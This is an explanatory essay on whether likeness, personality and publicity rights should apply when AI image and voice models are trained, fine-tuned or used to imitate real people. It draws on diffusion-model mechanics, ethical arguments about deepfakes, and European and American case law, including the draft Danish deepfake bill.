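# Should likeness and personality rights limit what AI models learn about individuals?

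## The rights at issue and the stages at which a model meets a person

Generative AI models learn to produce new images, sound and text by training on very large collections of existing material. Because those collections include photographs and recordings of real people, some models can produce a convincing picture of a named person, or speech in that person's voice. A user can also adapt a model to imitate someone who was not in the collection. In April 2023, a song with AI imitations of the singers Drake and The Weeknd drew more than fifteen million views on social media, although neither singer had known of it before its release. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) begins with that song and calls such imitations digital replicas, meaning images, videos or recordings that depict a person realistically but falsely. The term also covers replicas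 that the person welcomes, as when the musician Randy Travis, who has had limited speech since a stroke, used generative AI to release his first song in over a decade.

The law on using people's faces and voices is much older than AI models. Legislators, courts and developers now have to settle whether it should apply while a developer trains a model, when somebody adapts the model to one individual, or only once an imitation exists or reaches the public.

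### The legal terms

A person's *likeness* is whatever lets others recognise them, chiefly the face, the body and the voice. Some legislatures define it more broadly. Indiana's, for example, includes gestures and mannerisms. The other terms refer to kinds of legal control over likeness.

A *personality right* protects a person's dignity and self-determination, including control of their own image and voice. The concept is mainly continental European, and the right belongs to everyone, famous or not. According to Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026), these rights are traditionally non-transferable, primarily defensive and only partly commercial. A person can forbid a use, or permit it for a fee, but cannot sell the right itself.

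The *right of publicity*, a matter of American state law, gives a person control over the commercial use of their name, image, voice or other marks of identity. Courts developed it for celebrities, because the older privacy claims did not suit careers that depend on being seen. According to *AI and Personality Rights*, a primer from the American advocacy group Public Knowledge, most people's likenesses have no commercial value and these claims do not aim to protect them. (Public Knowledge calls the claims "personality rights", a common American usage very different from the European one.) Several states class the right of publicity as intellectual property. The holder can license it (permit certain uses) and, in many states, assign it (sell it outright). By the U.S. Copyright Office's count, the right survives the holder's death in twenty-seven states, for periods ranging from 20 years in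 Virginia to, in Tennessee, as long as someone keeps exploiting it.

*Data protection* law governs what organisations do with information about identifiable living people. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires anyone who collects, stores or otherwise uses such information to have a lawful ground for doing so. It also gives people rights such as access, objection and erasure. Every living individual has these rights and cannot sell them; they can only consent to a use of their information, and can later withdraw that consent.

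European and American image rights may differ less in practice than their origins suggest. Karabegovic (2026), in *Deepfakes, the Right of Publicity, and the Right to One's Own Image*, a student thesis, concludes that against deepfakes both serve to stop others from appropriating a person's identity. That comparison concerns finished deepfakes, but data protection covers the handling of a photograph or recording, so it can apply long before anyone makes an imitation. The rules on selling these rights may also change, because a Danish bill would create a new and potentially transferable intellectual property right in voice and appearance. Verfassungsblog expected the bill to take effect on 31 March 2026, but the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) still described it as a proposal in June.

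### How an image generator learns a name and a face

A model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with an input to compute an output. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to a set of examples. For a text-to-image model, the examples are pictures with captions. LAION-5B, a dataset used to train one version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, lists 5.85 billion such pairs from the web.

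Stable Diffusion and many of its rivals rely on a method called diffusion, which *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a long article on AI and copyright, explains in two passes. In the first, software adds random noise to a training picture, step by step, until only something like television static remains. In the second, a neural network learns to undo the damage. It receives a noisy picture together with the caption and has to estimate the noise, so that subtracting the estimate brings the original back. In the usual notation:

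$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon \qquad\qquad L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_0$ is the original picture, $\epsilon$ is the added noise, and $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ increases, so less of the original remains at each step. The network has weights $\theta$, and its estimate of the noise is $\epsilon_\theta$. The caption, which another network has turned into numbers, is $c$. Training changes $\theta$ to make the average squared error $L$ small.

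A person's name enters the formula only through the caption, $c$. Suppose several thousand pictures show the same face and have captions with the same name. When heavy noise obscures the face, the caption is the best clue to whose it is. Using the name to predict that face reduces the error, so training favours weights that do so. To generate a picture, the program starts from random noise, replaces the caption with the user's prompt and removes the estimated noise a little at a time. If the prompt contains the name, each step brings the picture closer to the face. The result is normally a new picture, though models sometimes reproduce a specific training image, which researchers call memorisation. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from imitation, where a recognisable person appears in response to prompts unlike the training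 captions.

Verma and colleagues also tried to find out how many pictures this takes. They estimated how often each of several hundred celebrities and politicians appeared in the training data of three Stable Diffusion versions, then used face-recognition software to compare generated faces with real ones. Resemblance rose sharply at somewhere between 234 and 527 pictures, depending on the model version and the group of people. The study compared different people with different counts because retraining a model with more or fewer pictures of one person would have been far too expensive. The models are also old now, so the figures are best read as rough estimates for that generation.

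Two exceptions also fit the account above, in which a name, or something very close to it, has to occur often with one clearly visible face. The model imitated the actor Thandiwe Newton well even though only 172 pictures carried that spelling of her name, but another 12,177 carried the spelling "Thandie". Cacee Cobb had 706 pictures and the model imitated her badly, apparently because only six showed her alone.

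Voice models learn from recordings. Software measures the strength of each frequency in the sound over time, and training adjusts the model's weights until it can produce similar patterns, for example from a written script. The California State Assembly's *Usage of Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) in the Entertainment Industry* (2024), a background paper for a hearing, lists common training sets, including one with YouTube recordings of more than 7,000 celebrities speaking. Names matter less for voice models because many voice-cloning systems compute a numerical summary of a speaker from a sample and use it much as an image generator uses a caption. They can therefore imitate someone whose name appears nowhere in the data. Language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. They learn what tends to follow a person's name in writing,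 or the turns of phrase in the person's own texts.

### Three people and seven stages

The examples below use three invented people. An actor has 20,000 photographs on public websites, most with the actor's name in the caption. A private person has 20 photographs on a public social media account. A voice performer, whose face hardly anyone knows, has two hours of recordings online.

Any of these rights can be at issue at seven stages: collection, base training, fine-tuning, reference conditioning, output, publication and later removal. It matters to separate them because rules about data, computing power or human oversight may affect each stage of development differently, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Different organisations may also carry out each stage, which is why *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an essay on copyright, rejects any single legal analysis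 for the whole chain.

Collection begins when somebody posts a picture, usually without thinking about AI. A dataset compiler's software later gathers the picture and its caption. The compiler need not be the model's developer. For example, LAION, a non-profit, published lists of picture addresses and captions, and the makers of Stable Diffusion fetched the pictures. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* explains that nobody has an effective way to know everything a dataset of this size contains. The actor is almost certainly in it, and the private person may be but has no easy way to find out.

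In base training the developer uses the dataset to make a base model, a general model that others can use or adapt. In 2023 the computing cost six to eight figures in dollars, so relatively few organisations did it. The actor's 20,000 pictures are far above the numbers that Verma and colleagues found, and the private person's total is far below them, so a base model of that generation could probably draw the actor from a name alone but very probably could not draw the private person. The developer then either keeps the weights on its own servers and offers access, or publishes them so that anyone can run and alter the model without supervision.

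Fine-tuning is further training of a base model. Developers use it to improve a model at some task, but an individual can also fine-tune a model on pictures of one person, which is called subject-specific fine-tuning. The common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which people can share as a file. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted more than 34,000 models of identifiable people on the hosting site Civitai at the end of 2024, with almost 15 million downloads. Of the roughly 2,000 models they examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96 per cent depicted women. Nearly half of the Civitai uploaders had shared a single model, while one account had shared 975. So the actors at this stage are hobbyists, the sites that host their files and the people who download them.

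Many model makers reported using as few as 20 pictures, about as many as a private person might have online. According to one tutorial, the process could take 15 minutes on a consumer computer. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, so they did not test how good such a model is.

In reference conditioning, the user supplies a photograph or recording at the moment of use, and the model takes it as an extra input alongside the prompt. This involves no training, so the weights don't change and no adapter is left over afterwards. One good photograph may be enough, and voice systems can work from a short sample, so the performer's two hours are plenty. The user acts at this stage, along with any company that runs the service.

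At the output stage, a user chooses what to request and the model generates a picture or recording. The operator of an online service can refuse the request or check the result before delivering it, but someone who runs a publicly released model at home can do without such filters. Publishing the result is a separate act, often by the same user but sometimes by a stranger who passes the file on, and it involves the platforms that host and spread it.

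Later removal can mean that a platform takes down a picture or an adapter, that a compiler deletes an entry from a dataset, or that a developer changes a trained model so that it no longer generates the person's likeness (concept erasure). Doing one of these does not accomplish the others. Hosting services withdrew LAION-5B in 2023 after researchers found child sexual abuse images at web addresses it listed, but the withdrawal did not change the weights of models already trained on it.

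### Three places to put the protection

One answer is to protect people at the training stage, for instance by requiring consent before a developer uses pictures labelled with a person's name. One advantage is that the developer can act once, before the model can imitate that person and before anyone has copied the weights.

Others would put the protection at fine-tuning, arguing that whoever trains an adapter has picked out one individual and knows whose permission to seek. Hawkins and colleagues propose something similar, that hosting sites ask for evidence of consent before accepting a model of a real person.

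The last possibility is to protect people only at output. Supporters can argue that the same technical ability serves both Randy Travis and the maker of a fake advertisement, and that only what each person made and how they used it distinguishes them. The U.S. Copyright Office recommended a federal statute that would apply late in the output stage, with liability for distributing an unauthorised replica or making it available, "but not the act of creation alone".

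## What harm the protection is meant to prevent

When protection should apply depends partly on what is wrong with imitating someone. Misleading viewers cannot happen before somebody sees the imitation, but if the wrong is making a decision that belonged to the person, it may happen much earlier. American law doesn't settle which wrong the protection is meant to prevent. Post and Rothman, in *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity*, objected that the right of publicity forbids conduct without specifying which harm it addresses. They found four separate interests behind it: a person's performances, the commercial value of their identity, their control over that identity, and their dignity. Rothman (2026), in *Reframing Deepfakes*, also counts harm to the public, which a deceptive replica can cause even when the person depicted has agreed to it.

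A single fake advertisement can fool customers, cost an actor a fee, embarrass the actor and run without the actor's permission. Cases where only one of these wrongs occurs help show which stage each wrong belongs to.

### Deceiving the public

The argument from deception is that people rely on recordings to find out what others have said and done, and a realistic replica that passes for a recording gives them false beliefs. The victims include the person depicted as well as voters, customers and relatives tricked by a cloned voice into sending money. Lemley (2019) suggests that a "trademark-like right against deception" could give the right of publicity the limits it lacks.

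De Ruiter (2021) points out in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* that "deceive" is a verb of achievement, so nobody has deceived anyone until somebody accepts a falsehood. If a husband makes a video of his wife appearing on a famous late-night show and plays it to her, she isn't deceived. Training a model or making a replica therefore doesn't deceive anyone by itself, and a clear label can often prevent the deception.

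One related harm begins earlier, when people learn that convincing fakes are possible. They then trust genuine recordings less, and a liar can more easily dismiss a real one. But this harm comes from the technology in general, so removing the actor from the training data would do almost nothing to reduce it.

Relying on deception alone leaves out much of the harm. If classmates pass around a sexual image of the private person that is clearly labelled as AI-generated, nobody is deceived, but the private person is still humiliated. Rothman accepts that this injury exists without deception, though its scale may differ.

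### Taking commercial value

A Missouri court stated the commercial argument in 1911. If a person's appearance has value, the judges asked, "why is it not the property of him who gives it the value"? If appearance is property, and nobody may take another's property without permission, then any unlicensed commercial use is a wrong.

Post and Rothman think this goes too far, since biographers, gossip magazines and film databases all profit from famous people's identities. They also doubt that society needs to encourage fame for its own sake. They see a better case for protecting performances, which add something to culture. In *Zacchini* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with a human cannonball after a television station broadcast his act without permission. In their view, a studio that digitally reworked Tom Cruise's footage from *Top Gun* for a sequel could violate his interest in his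 performance, but hiring someone to imitate him would not.

A generative model is hard to group with either studio because it draws on recorded performances, like the studio that reuses footage, but normally produces new movements and sounds, like the imitator.

Most commercial losses also come after a model has learned from someone. The voice performer loses narration work only when a client uses a clone instead, however well a model has already learned the voice. Unjust enrichment could begin sooner, because a developer may profit from a model whose value comes partly from people's recordings. Emma Perot made this argument in a talk summarised in the conference notes *WIPIP Panel 3* (2026), saying that companies train on people's personas and license the results to others without paying those people. Perot also argued that this weakens the incentive to perform, but conceded that the point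 does not apply to the average social media user.

The commercial argument might support paying performers at the training stage, but it offers very little to private people at any stage, because their likenesses have hardly any market value to take.

### Insult to dignity

De Ruiter argues that wrongful deepfakes are distinguished mainly by portraying people in ways they would object to. The argument starts from Kant's principle that nobody may treat another person merely as a means. It adds the idea, drawn from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that people are their bodies and do not simply have them. Others know us by our face and voice, and we partly know ourselves by them. Using a realistic copy of someone's face or voice to show them doing something they would refuse to do therefore disregards their will and interferes with how their identity forms among other people.

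De Ruiter supports this with a journalist's interviews with women who had discovered fake pornography of themselves. One of them, Kate, described wanting desperately to say "That's not me!" She said a still picture can be obviously false, but seeing her own face move and react made her panic.

De Ruiter derives a right to digital self-representation from this. The right forbids others to manipulate data representing a person's face or voice into highly realistic footage to which that person would object, but it does not let people dictate every portrayal of themselves. Whether a given deepfake is wrong also depends on whether it deceives viewers and on the maker's intent. De Ruiter calls deepfake technology morally suspect but not inherently wrong, because it can also restore a voice lost to illness.

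In *Copyright or personality rights?*, Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026) also base protection on dignity, but for a different reason. They argue that a face or voice is not a creation that the law needs to reward, so legal protection should secure the person's dignity rather than encourage a trade in replicas.

If the protection is meant to preserve dignity, training is too early a point to apply it. Training can give a model the ability to portray the actor in many ways, but it does not itself produce a portrayal, and some portrayals might be welcome. The wrong seems to arise when somebody makes an objectionable replica, and publication makes it worse. Publication can also add a separate wrong, which *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* describes as "illocutionary wronging", in which a fake forces its victim to deny it when they would rather have said nothing.

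### A replica that nobody else ever sees

The clearest test of whether making a replica is wrong in itself is a case where nobody else ever sees it. In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) discusses an example from the philosopher Carl Öhman. One person puts pictures of themselves online, and another uses them to make a pornographic deepfake. The technology guarantees that the subject will never find out and that nobody can share the file. Öhman expects most people to think the maker has still done something wrong. Yet most people do not condemn a private sexual fantasy about the same person, and it is hard to say how the two differ when secrecy is guaranteed. Öhman calls this the pervert's dilemma.

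Öhman's own solution is that deepfake pornography, unlike private fantasy as such, belongs to a wider system that degrades women. Nearly all the models that Hawkins and colleagues examined were of women, which fits Öhman's claim about deepfakes. Kirkpatrick agrees that this system explains much of the harm but denies that it explains the wrong in each case. If the victim were a rich and powerful man, Kirkpatrick argues, most people would think the maker had wronged him too.

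Kirkpatrick's alternative is that the maker takes an authority that belongs to the subject. Some acts wrong people without harming them, such as trespassing without leaving a trace. Someone you owe £50 also wrongs you if, before you can pay, they steal your chequebook and forge your signature for exactly that amount. The cheque states a true debt, but only you had the right to sign it. Kirkpatrick argues that a person should likewise be the sole author of performances that carry their face or voice. The content need not be false or degrading for the act to be wrong. Even a frame-by-frame recreation of a scene an actor really performed would be wrong if nobody had asked them.

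Requiring permission for every use of a person's likeness could easily forbid too much. Kirkpatrick argues that no permission is needed by a customer who shows a hairdresser a stranger's photograph, a hobbyist who paints a celebrity in oils, a cartoonist who mocks a politician or someone who fantasises over a yearbook picture. The painter and the cartoonist interpret the subject through their own skill, and the other two make no replica. Deepfake software, by contrast, processes data from the person's face to simulate their presence, and it produces a file that exists outside anyone's mind. Kirkpatrick calls this "algorithmic conscription".

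The distinction is useful but imperfect. Someone could describe the private person's face in words and adjust the prompt until an image generator produced a good match, without giving the model a photograph of them. The result might be as realistic as an ordinary deepfake, but it is unclear whether Kirkpatrick's objection would apply.

Not everyone will share the theory's starting intuition that making deepfake pornography is wrong even if it is kept private. The philosophers Story and Jenkins, whom Kirkpatrick discusses, think that distributing it without consent is inherently wrong but find it "not obvious" that making it purely for oneself is. Kirkpatrick acknowledges a stalemate and offers the theory to those who already share the intuition.

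A legislator does not have to resolve the stalemate. Öhman's example depends on ruling out discovery and sharing, which nobody can guarantee on an ordinary computer, because files leak and people change their minds about keeping them private. That risk is a good practical reason to restrict the private creation of sexual replicas, even for someone who thinks a perfectly secret one would wrong nobody. It is a weaker reason to restrict harmless replicas, such as the husband's late-night show.

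### Loss of control over one's identity

Kirkpatrick's argument is a version of the more general one that people have an interest in deciding who may do what with their identity, and that anyone who uses it without permission takes that decision away from them, whether or not the use deceives, degrades or makes money. Haemmerli drew on Kant to justify a right of publicity based on autonomy, covering both the economic and moral sides of a person's need for control. Rothman likewise traces a long legal tradition in which people have both liberty-based and property-based rights in their names and likenesses.

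Treating likeness as property can conflict with protecting autonomy, because owners can normally sell their property. If an actor sells a studio all future control over their face, the studio has respected the actor's property but may leave them with very little autonomy. Rothman (2012), in *The Inalienable Right of Publicity*, questions whether a right so bound up with the person can be transferable at all. This affects what consent should mean at every stage. Permission to train on a performer's recordings seems to give the performer much less control if they can never withdraw it, or if they gave it in a contract written before such models existed.

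The argument from control can also support a complaint much earlier than the other arguments can. Under contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's influential theory of privacy, whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on the norms of the setting in which people shared it. The private person posted 20 photographs for friends and acquaintances. On this view, passing them to a company that builds image generators breaks those norms and wrongs the person as soon as the photographs are collected, whether or not the resulting model can draw the person. The actor's publicity photographs are a harder case, because the actor wanted strangers to see them, though perhaps not to use them to build a substitute.

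One objection is that norms change, so if everybody comes to expect developers to collect whatever is online, collection may no longer seem to violate anything. Nissenbaum answers that a new practice also has to serve the values of the setting, so a company cannot make a practice acceptable just by making it common. People can still disagree about what those values are, and those who post pictures publicly do not all want the same thing.

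### Whether learning is already a use

Someone who accepts that people should control the use of their likeness can still reasonably deny that training uses it. People learn faces all the time without permission. A casting director remembers thousands of actors, and a caricaturist studies a politician's face. If the caricaturist does something wrong, it is in what they draw rather than in studying the face.

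Each person's contribution to the training data is also tiny. If all the actor's 20,000 photographs were in LAION-5B, they would make up about one picture in 290,000, and the private person's 20 would make up about one in 290 million. Removing either set would hardly change the model's general ability to draw faces, and most of its output would show neither person. Finally, the ability to do harm does not by itself make a technology wrong, since, as De Ruiter observes, one can do great harm with a chainsaw.

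One reply is that people's freedom to remember faces does not settle what a company may do with billions of pictures, because scale affects the harm. Schultz (2023), in *The Right of Publicity*, gives the example of Abigail Roberson, an American who sued in the early twentieth century after a company printed 25,000 copies of her portrait. Schultz argues that if an artist had drawn her face by hand on individual pamphlets, she might still have sued, but the harm and the public concern would have been far smaller. However, scale makes the whole practice more important while making each person's share of it smaller, so it supports rules for the practice better than it supports a claim by each individual.

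Another reply is that training involves copying. A person who remembers a face keeps no photograph, whereas a developer downloads the file and processes it many times. This difference may be enough for a law on copying or personal data to apply. It does not show that the developer has wronged the person by using their likeness, because the developer would make the same copies of a picture of an empty street.

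Schultz offers a more direct argument, about face-recognition systems. A company that shows its security guards a photograph so that they can recognise someone is using that person's image, so training software for the same purpose should also count as use, even though no human audience sees the picture. The analogy is persuasive for face recognition, where the customer pays to have particular people identified, and for an adapter, because whoever trains one has chosen the person. It is less persuasive for an image generator, whose developer may have no interest in any particular face.

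The best reply is that training produces something that can be passed on. Unlike the caricaturist's ability to draw the politician, a model's weights are easy to copy, and anyone who obtains them can produce the same face. Copying a neighbour's house key is objectionable even before anyone uses it, though learning how locks work is not. An adapter trained on one person closely resembles the copied key. A base model contains a great deal of general knowledge about how faces look, but for some people it also contains enough to reproduce their particular face.

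This reply covers only the people in the data whom the model can depict. A base model of the kind Verma and colleagues studied could probably draw the actor but not the private person, so only the actor can make this complaint about base training. The private person can make it once somebody trains an adapter on the 20 photographs.

Reference conditioning lets a user supply a photograph for the model to imitate. If one photograph of a private person is enough for a good imitation, keeping that person's pictures out of the training data would not prevent it, because the imitation comes from the model's general skill and the supplied photograph. Anyone who wants to stop the imitation has to act when the user supplies the photograph or when the replica appears.

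Even when training gives a model a transferable ability to imitate someone, a rule against such training is easier to defend as a precaution than as a response to an insult or deception that has already happened. A developer who keeps the weights private and reliably blocks replicas has removed most of the danger that would justify the precaution. Those safeguards won't satisfy someone who thinks that using a person's face without permission is itself wrong, and who wants the developer to ask first.

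### A performer made from many people

Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "actress" that drew wide attention in 2025, is a test case for these arguments because it is not meant to depict a real person. The American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, objected that the software behind the character had been trained on many performers' work without permission or payment. Suppose that the union is right and that the character resembles no particular performer.

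An audience that knows a performer is synthetic has not been deceived about anyone. Rothman thinks the law may reasonably help people choose knowingly whether to watch such a performer, but generally should not interfere once they can. The synthetic character also does not portray any real performer doing something they would refuse to do. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* identifies a form of objectification in pornography that fuses parts of different women into "pliable characters incapable of giving consent". That is a serious objection to sexual composites, but it does not obviously extend to a character in an ordinary comedy sketch.

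Kirkpatrick's idea of authorship doesn't help much either, because no real person appears to be the author of what the character does. A performer could still object to being used as raw material. But for that to be an objection about likeness, the performer would have to show that the software used something that identifies them, and we are assuming that nobody can find any such thing in the result.

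The remaining complaint is commercial, and it is strong. A studio that uses a synthetic performer instead of hiring actors takes work from them, but it takes work equally from actors whose films were never in the training data. The lost work is a result of competition, and the objection to training is about unpaid labour, so neither complaint depends on an actor's likeness. Copyright, contracts and collective bargaining fit these complaints better than a likeness right, which would have to treat a general resemblance to human actors as belonging to each of them.

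The assumption that the character resembles nobody still needs checking, because a composite can come to resemble one person, especially if its makers used that person's pictures to refine it or named them in prompts. If people who know a performer recognise the performer's face, voice or distinctive manner in the character, that performer has the same complaint as the subject of any other replica, even if the character is called a composite.

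## How far European image rights reach before publication

European image rights rest largely on the idea that people should control their own likeness, which may require the law to protect them from the moment somebody collects their photographs. Yet many of these rights began as rules about printing pictures in newspapers. How early each right applies depends on whether it covers taking a likeness, keeping it, imitating it or publishing it. A developer who copies photographs from the web into a training set is keeping likenesses that other people took. A user who generates a replica is imitating a likeness, and may or may not publish the result. Training is harder to classify, because a model's weights may make an imitation possible without containing any photograph.

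### Two Strasbourg judgments

The European Court of Human Rights derives a right to one's own image from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The Convention binds states, not companies, but a state can breach it by failing to protect one private party from another. The court's judgments therefore affect the protection national courts must provide.

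In *Von Hannover v. Germany* (2004), Princess Caroline of Monaco complained about German magazines that had printed photographs of her shopping, riding and on holiday. The German courts had ruled that someone so famous must put up with such pictures unless she had withdrawn to a secluded place. The European Court of Human Rights found that Germany should have protected her, because she held no public office and the pictures fed readers' curiosity without contributing to any debate of general interest. She lost a second case in 2012 over a photograph of a skiing holiday, because it illustrated an article on how her family was coping with her father's illness.

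Both cases were about publication, and the test the judges used makes little sense without it, because a picture can add to public debate only if the public sees it. A court looking at a training set would need to weigh something else against the person's privacy, such as the developer's interest in research or business.

*Reklos and Davourlis v. Greece* (2009) is more useful here because nobody had published anything. A professional photographer entered the staff-only sterile unit of a private clinic and, without the parents' consent, took two pictures of a newborn baby to offer to them. The clinic refused to give the parents the negatives, and the Greek courts dismissed their claim for compensation. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 8. It reasoned that the right to control one's image usually means refusing publication, but also covers objecting to someone else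 recording, keeping or reproducing the image. The court held that in circumstances like these the photographer needed consent when taking the pictures, because otherwise a stranger would hold an essential attribute of the child's personality and the family would have no say over what happened to it later.

### From two negatives to a training set

Much of this reasoning also applies to a training set. It treats keeping a picture as an interference in itself, for a reason that holds at least as strongly for datasets as for a clinic's negatives. The parents knew who had the negatives and how many there were, but a private person with 20 photographs on a public account cannot find out who has copied them or for what purpose.

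But the judges tied their ruling to the circumstances, which are different here. They stressed that the baby had done nothing, knowingly or by accident, to invite a photographer. The actor, however, posed for publicity photographs, and the private person posted the 20 pictures. The case closest to *Reklos* is a photograph that somebody else took and uploaded without the consent of the person in it.

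The comparison also weakens after training, because a developer can delete the photographs and keep the model. A base model very probably cannot draw the private person, so it is hard to argue that the developer still holds any image of them. The actor, whom the model can draw from a name, has a better argument, because the judges were worried about loss of control over later use. But they were considering photographic negatives, and a court would have to extend the ruling to cover weights.

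Even a court willing to extend *Reklos* might not forbid unlicensed training. The Convention leaves states some choice about how to protect people, and a state could argue that data protection law, the subject of the next section, already does enough. The photographer in *Reklos* also had a very weak competing interest, since the pictures were simply for sale to the parents.

The reasoning in *Reklos* fits an adapter much better than base training, since an adapter's maker keeps one chosen person's likeness in a reusable form. The case is a fairly strong precedent for an Article 8 right against subject-specific fine-tuning, but whether it supports a right against base training could be argued either way.

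### German law: display by statute, keeping by case law

In 1898 two photographers got into the house where Otto von Bismarck had just died and photographed the body. German law had no image right at the time, so the court had to rely on the trespass to order the pictures destroyed. The legislature created an image right in 1907 with the Kunsturhebergesetz, an artistic copyright statute whose rules on portraits are still in force.

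Section 22 requires a person's consent before anyone distributes or publicly displays their portrait. For ten years after the person's death, close relatives must consent instead. Section 23 lists exceptions, including portraits from contemporary history, landscapes in which people appear only incidentally, and pictures of public gatherings. These exceptions don't apply if publication would harm a legitimate interest of the person shown. Neither section covers taking or storing a photograph.

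An imitation can count as a portrait. In 2022 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated a poster of a Tina Turner lookalike as a portrait of Turner herself, though it let the show's promoters rely on artistic freedom. A convincing AI picture of the actor should therefore also fall under section 22, but again only when somebody distributes or displays it.

For acts before publication, German courts use the general right of personality, which they developed from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free development of the personality. In 2015 the Federal Court of Justice applied it to a photographer who had kept intimate pictures of a former partner. She had agreed to the pictures, and he had shown no sign of publishing them. The court still ordered him to delete them, because her consent had lasted only as long as the relationship and because holding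 such pictures gave him power over her. It refused her request that he also delete the ordinary pictures of her.

The general right of personality can apply to someone who merely keeps a picture, but courts have to weigh the interests in each case and give little weight to everyday photographs. The private person's 20 holiday pictures would probably count as everyday. German image rights therefore give the private person a doubtful claim against someone who compiles a training dataset, and a firmer one would have to come from data protection law.

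### The Berlin decision on a cloned voice

The Kunsturhebergesetz covers only portraits, so only the general right of personality protects a person's voice. The Berlin regional court (Landgericht Berlin II) applied that right to an AI voice clone on 20 August 2025. The claimant was a dubbing actor whom German audiences know as the voice of Bruce Willis. A YouTuber had used a synthetic voice that sounded like the actor's to narrate two political videos, which also promoted the YouTuber's online shop. Commenters recognised the voice. The YouTuber said he had obtained it lawfully from a software provider.

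The court held that a person's voice deserves protection just as their image does, whether a human or a computer imitates it. Some viewers would assume that the actor had lent his voice to the videos and perhaps agreed with them. The satire in the videos did not help the YouTuber, because it was not aimed at the actor. The YouTuber had used a familiar voice to draw attention to his own opinions and goods. The court awarded €4,000, or €2,000 per video, as the licence fee the two sides would reasonably have agreed.

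The decision is encouraging for the voice performer with two hours of recordings online, because it was enough that people could recognise the claimant. He did not have to show that the YouTuber had trained anything or copied a particular recording. For the same reason, the decision offers little guidance on training. The defendant was a customer who had published videos, and the court did not have to decide whether the software provider had wronged the actor by building the voice. It is also a first-instance judgment, which other German courts need not follow.

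### French law and private sexual replicas

Article 9 of the French Civil Code gives everyone the right to respect for their private life, and the courts derived the right to one's image from it. The Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, has described the image right as covering the capture, keeping, reproduction and use of a person's image. Under that description, a person in France can object earlier than section 22 allows in Germany. But French judges also balance the right against freedom of expression and information, and the description comes from disputes about identifiable pictures, which did not raise the question of whether a model's weights are an image.

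French criminal law is narrower. Article 226-8 of the Penal Code has long made it an offence to publish a misleading montage of someone's words or image. Since an amendment in 2024, it also covers AI-generated images or sound that represent a person without their consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or expressly labelled as such. The offence lies in sharing the content, whether with the public or with just one other person. The maximum penalty is one year in prison and a €15,000 fine, or two years and €45,000 if the offender used an online service. The article does not criminalise training a model or making a replica that the maker never shares.

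Article 226-8 mainly protects people against deception, because labelling content as AI-generated is a defence. It would not help a private person whose classmates share a labelled sexual image. France has a separate offence for sexual deepfakes, as IP Helpdesk notes, and labelling is not a defence to it.

Sexual replicas are also the main case in which European criminal law applies to the maker before anyone else sees the result. The Danish Criminal Code already punishes anyone who, without justification, produces sexual material by improperly manipulating someone's appearance. The United Kingdom has no general image right, but creating a sexually explicit deepfake without consent had become an offence there by early 2026, according to *Deepfakes* (Hugenholtz, 2026), an editorial by a Dutch professor of intellectual property law. The EU's new ban on nudification tools applies at an earlier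 stage, to the software itself.

### The Danish bill

The most closely watched new right proposed in Europe is Denmark's, which would protect people against the sharing of digital imitations. The government and six other parties agreed on 26 June 2025 to add it to the Copyright Act. The culture ministry opened a public consultation on 7 July with *Proposal for Act amending the Copyright Act*, a draft that would have taken effect on 31 March 2026. The Danish Ministry of Culture's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* (2025), which Denmark notified to the European Commission on 31 October 2025, moved the start to 1 July 2026, but that date also passed without a law.

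The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, then brought a bill to parliament on 8 October 2026, hoping it would apply from the new year (B.T., *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer*, 2026). Its adoption was still unconfirmed in early December. *Denmark's unique deepfake law* (Olson, 2026), a sponsored article by a lawyer, refers to a "new deepfake regime", but that wording does not show that parliament voted on the bill. The provisions below come from the draft notified in 2025, and the October 2026 bill may differ in detail.

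Under Section 73a, the general right, nobody may make a realistic digitally generated imitation of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without that person's consent. It protects every natural person, famous or not, Danish or foreign. The characteristics include appearance, voice and movements, and imitating one of them is enough if people could mistake the imitation for the real person, as they might with a distinctive voice.

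The ministry also uses that possibility of confusion to define "realistic". According to its notes, an imitation with discreet fangs or elven ears may still be realistic, but one with neon green skin and pink eyes probably is not. A digitally generated portrait in the style of a painting falls outside the right, because nobody would confuse it with reality. An imitation clearly labelled as computer-made will usually fall outside too.

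The treatment of labels is a weakness if the aim is to protect dignity or control. Leiden University (2025) reports an example in which the law professor Dirk Visser imagines making a film with a deepfake of a famous actor and disclosing this at the end. Visser objects that the film would still use the actor's image and voice without permission. Section 73a could still apply, because a notice in the closing credits might come too late to prevent confusion. A label shown throughout would probably take the film outside the section. If a sexual image of the private person carried the same label, that person would have to rely on the Criminal Code.

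Danish law already lets performers control recordings of their performances, but it does not stop anyone from imitating a performance. Section 65a of the draft would forbid making a realistic digital imitation of a performance available to the public without consent. The draft would also extend performers' protection to artists who do not perform a literary or artistic work, which would presumably include a human cannonball like the one in the *Zacchini* case. Unlike section 73a, section 65a would cover only nationals or residents of the European Economic Area.

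The two rights carry different remedies. The draft extends the Copyright Act's rule on compensation to section 65a, but someone relying on section 73a would have to claim money under the general law of damages. They could also get a court to order the removal of the imitation. Careless sharing can infringe section 73a, because neither intent nor impropriety is necessary, but nobody can go to prison for it.

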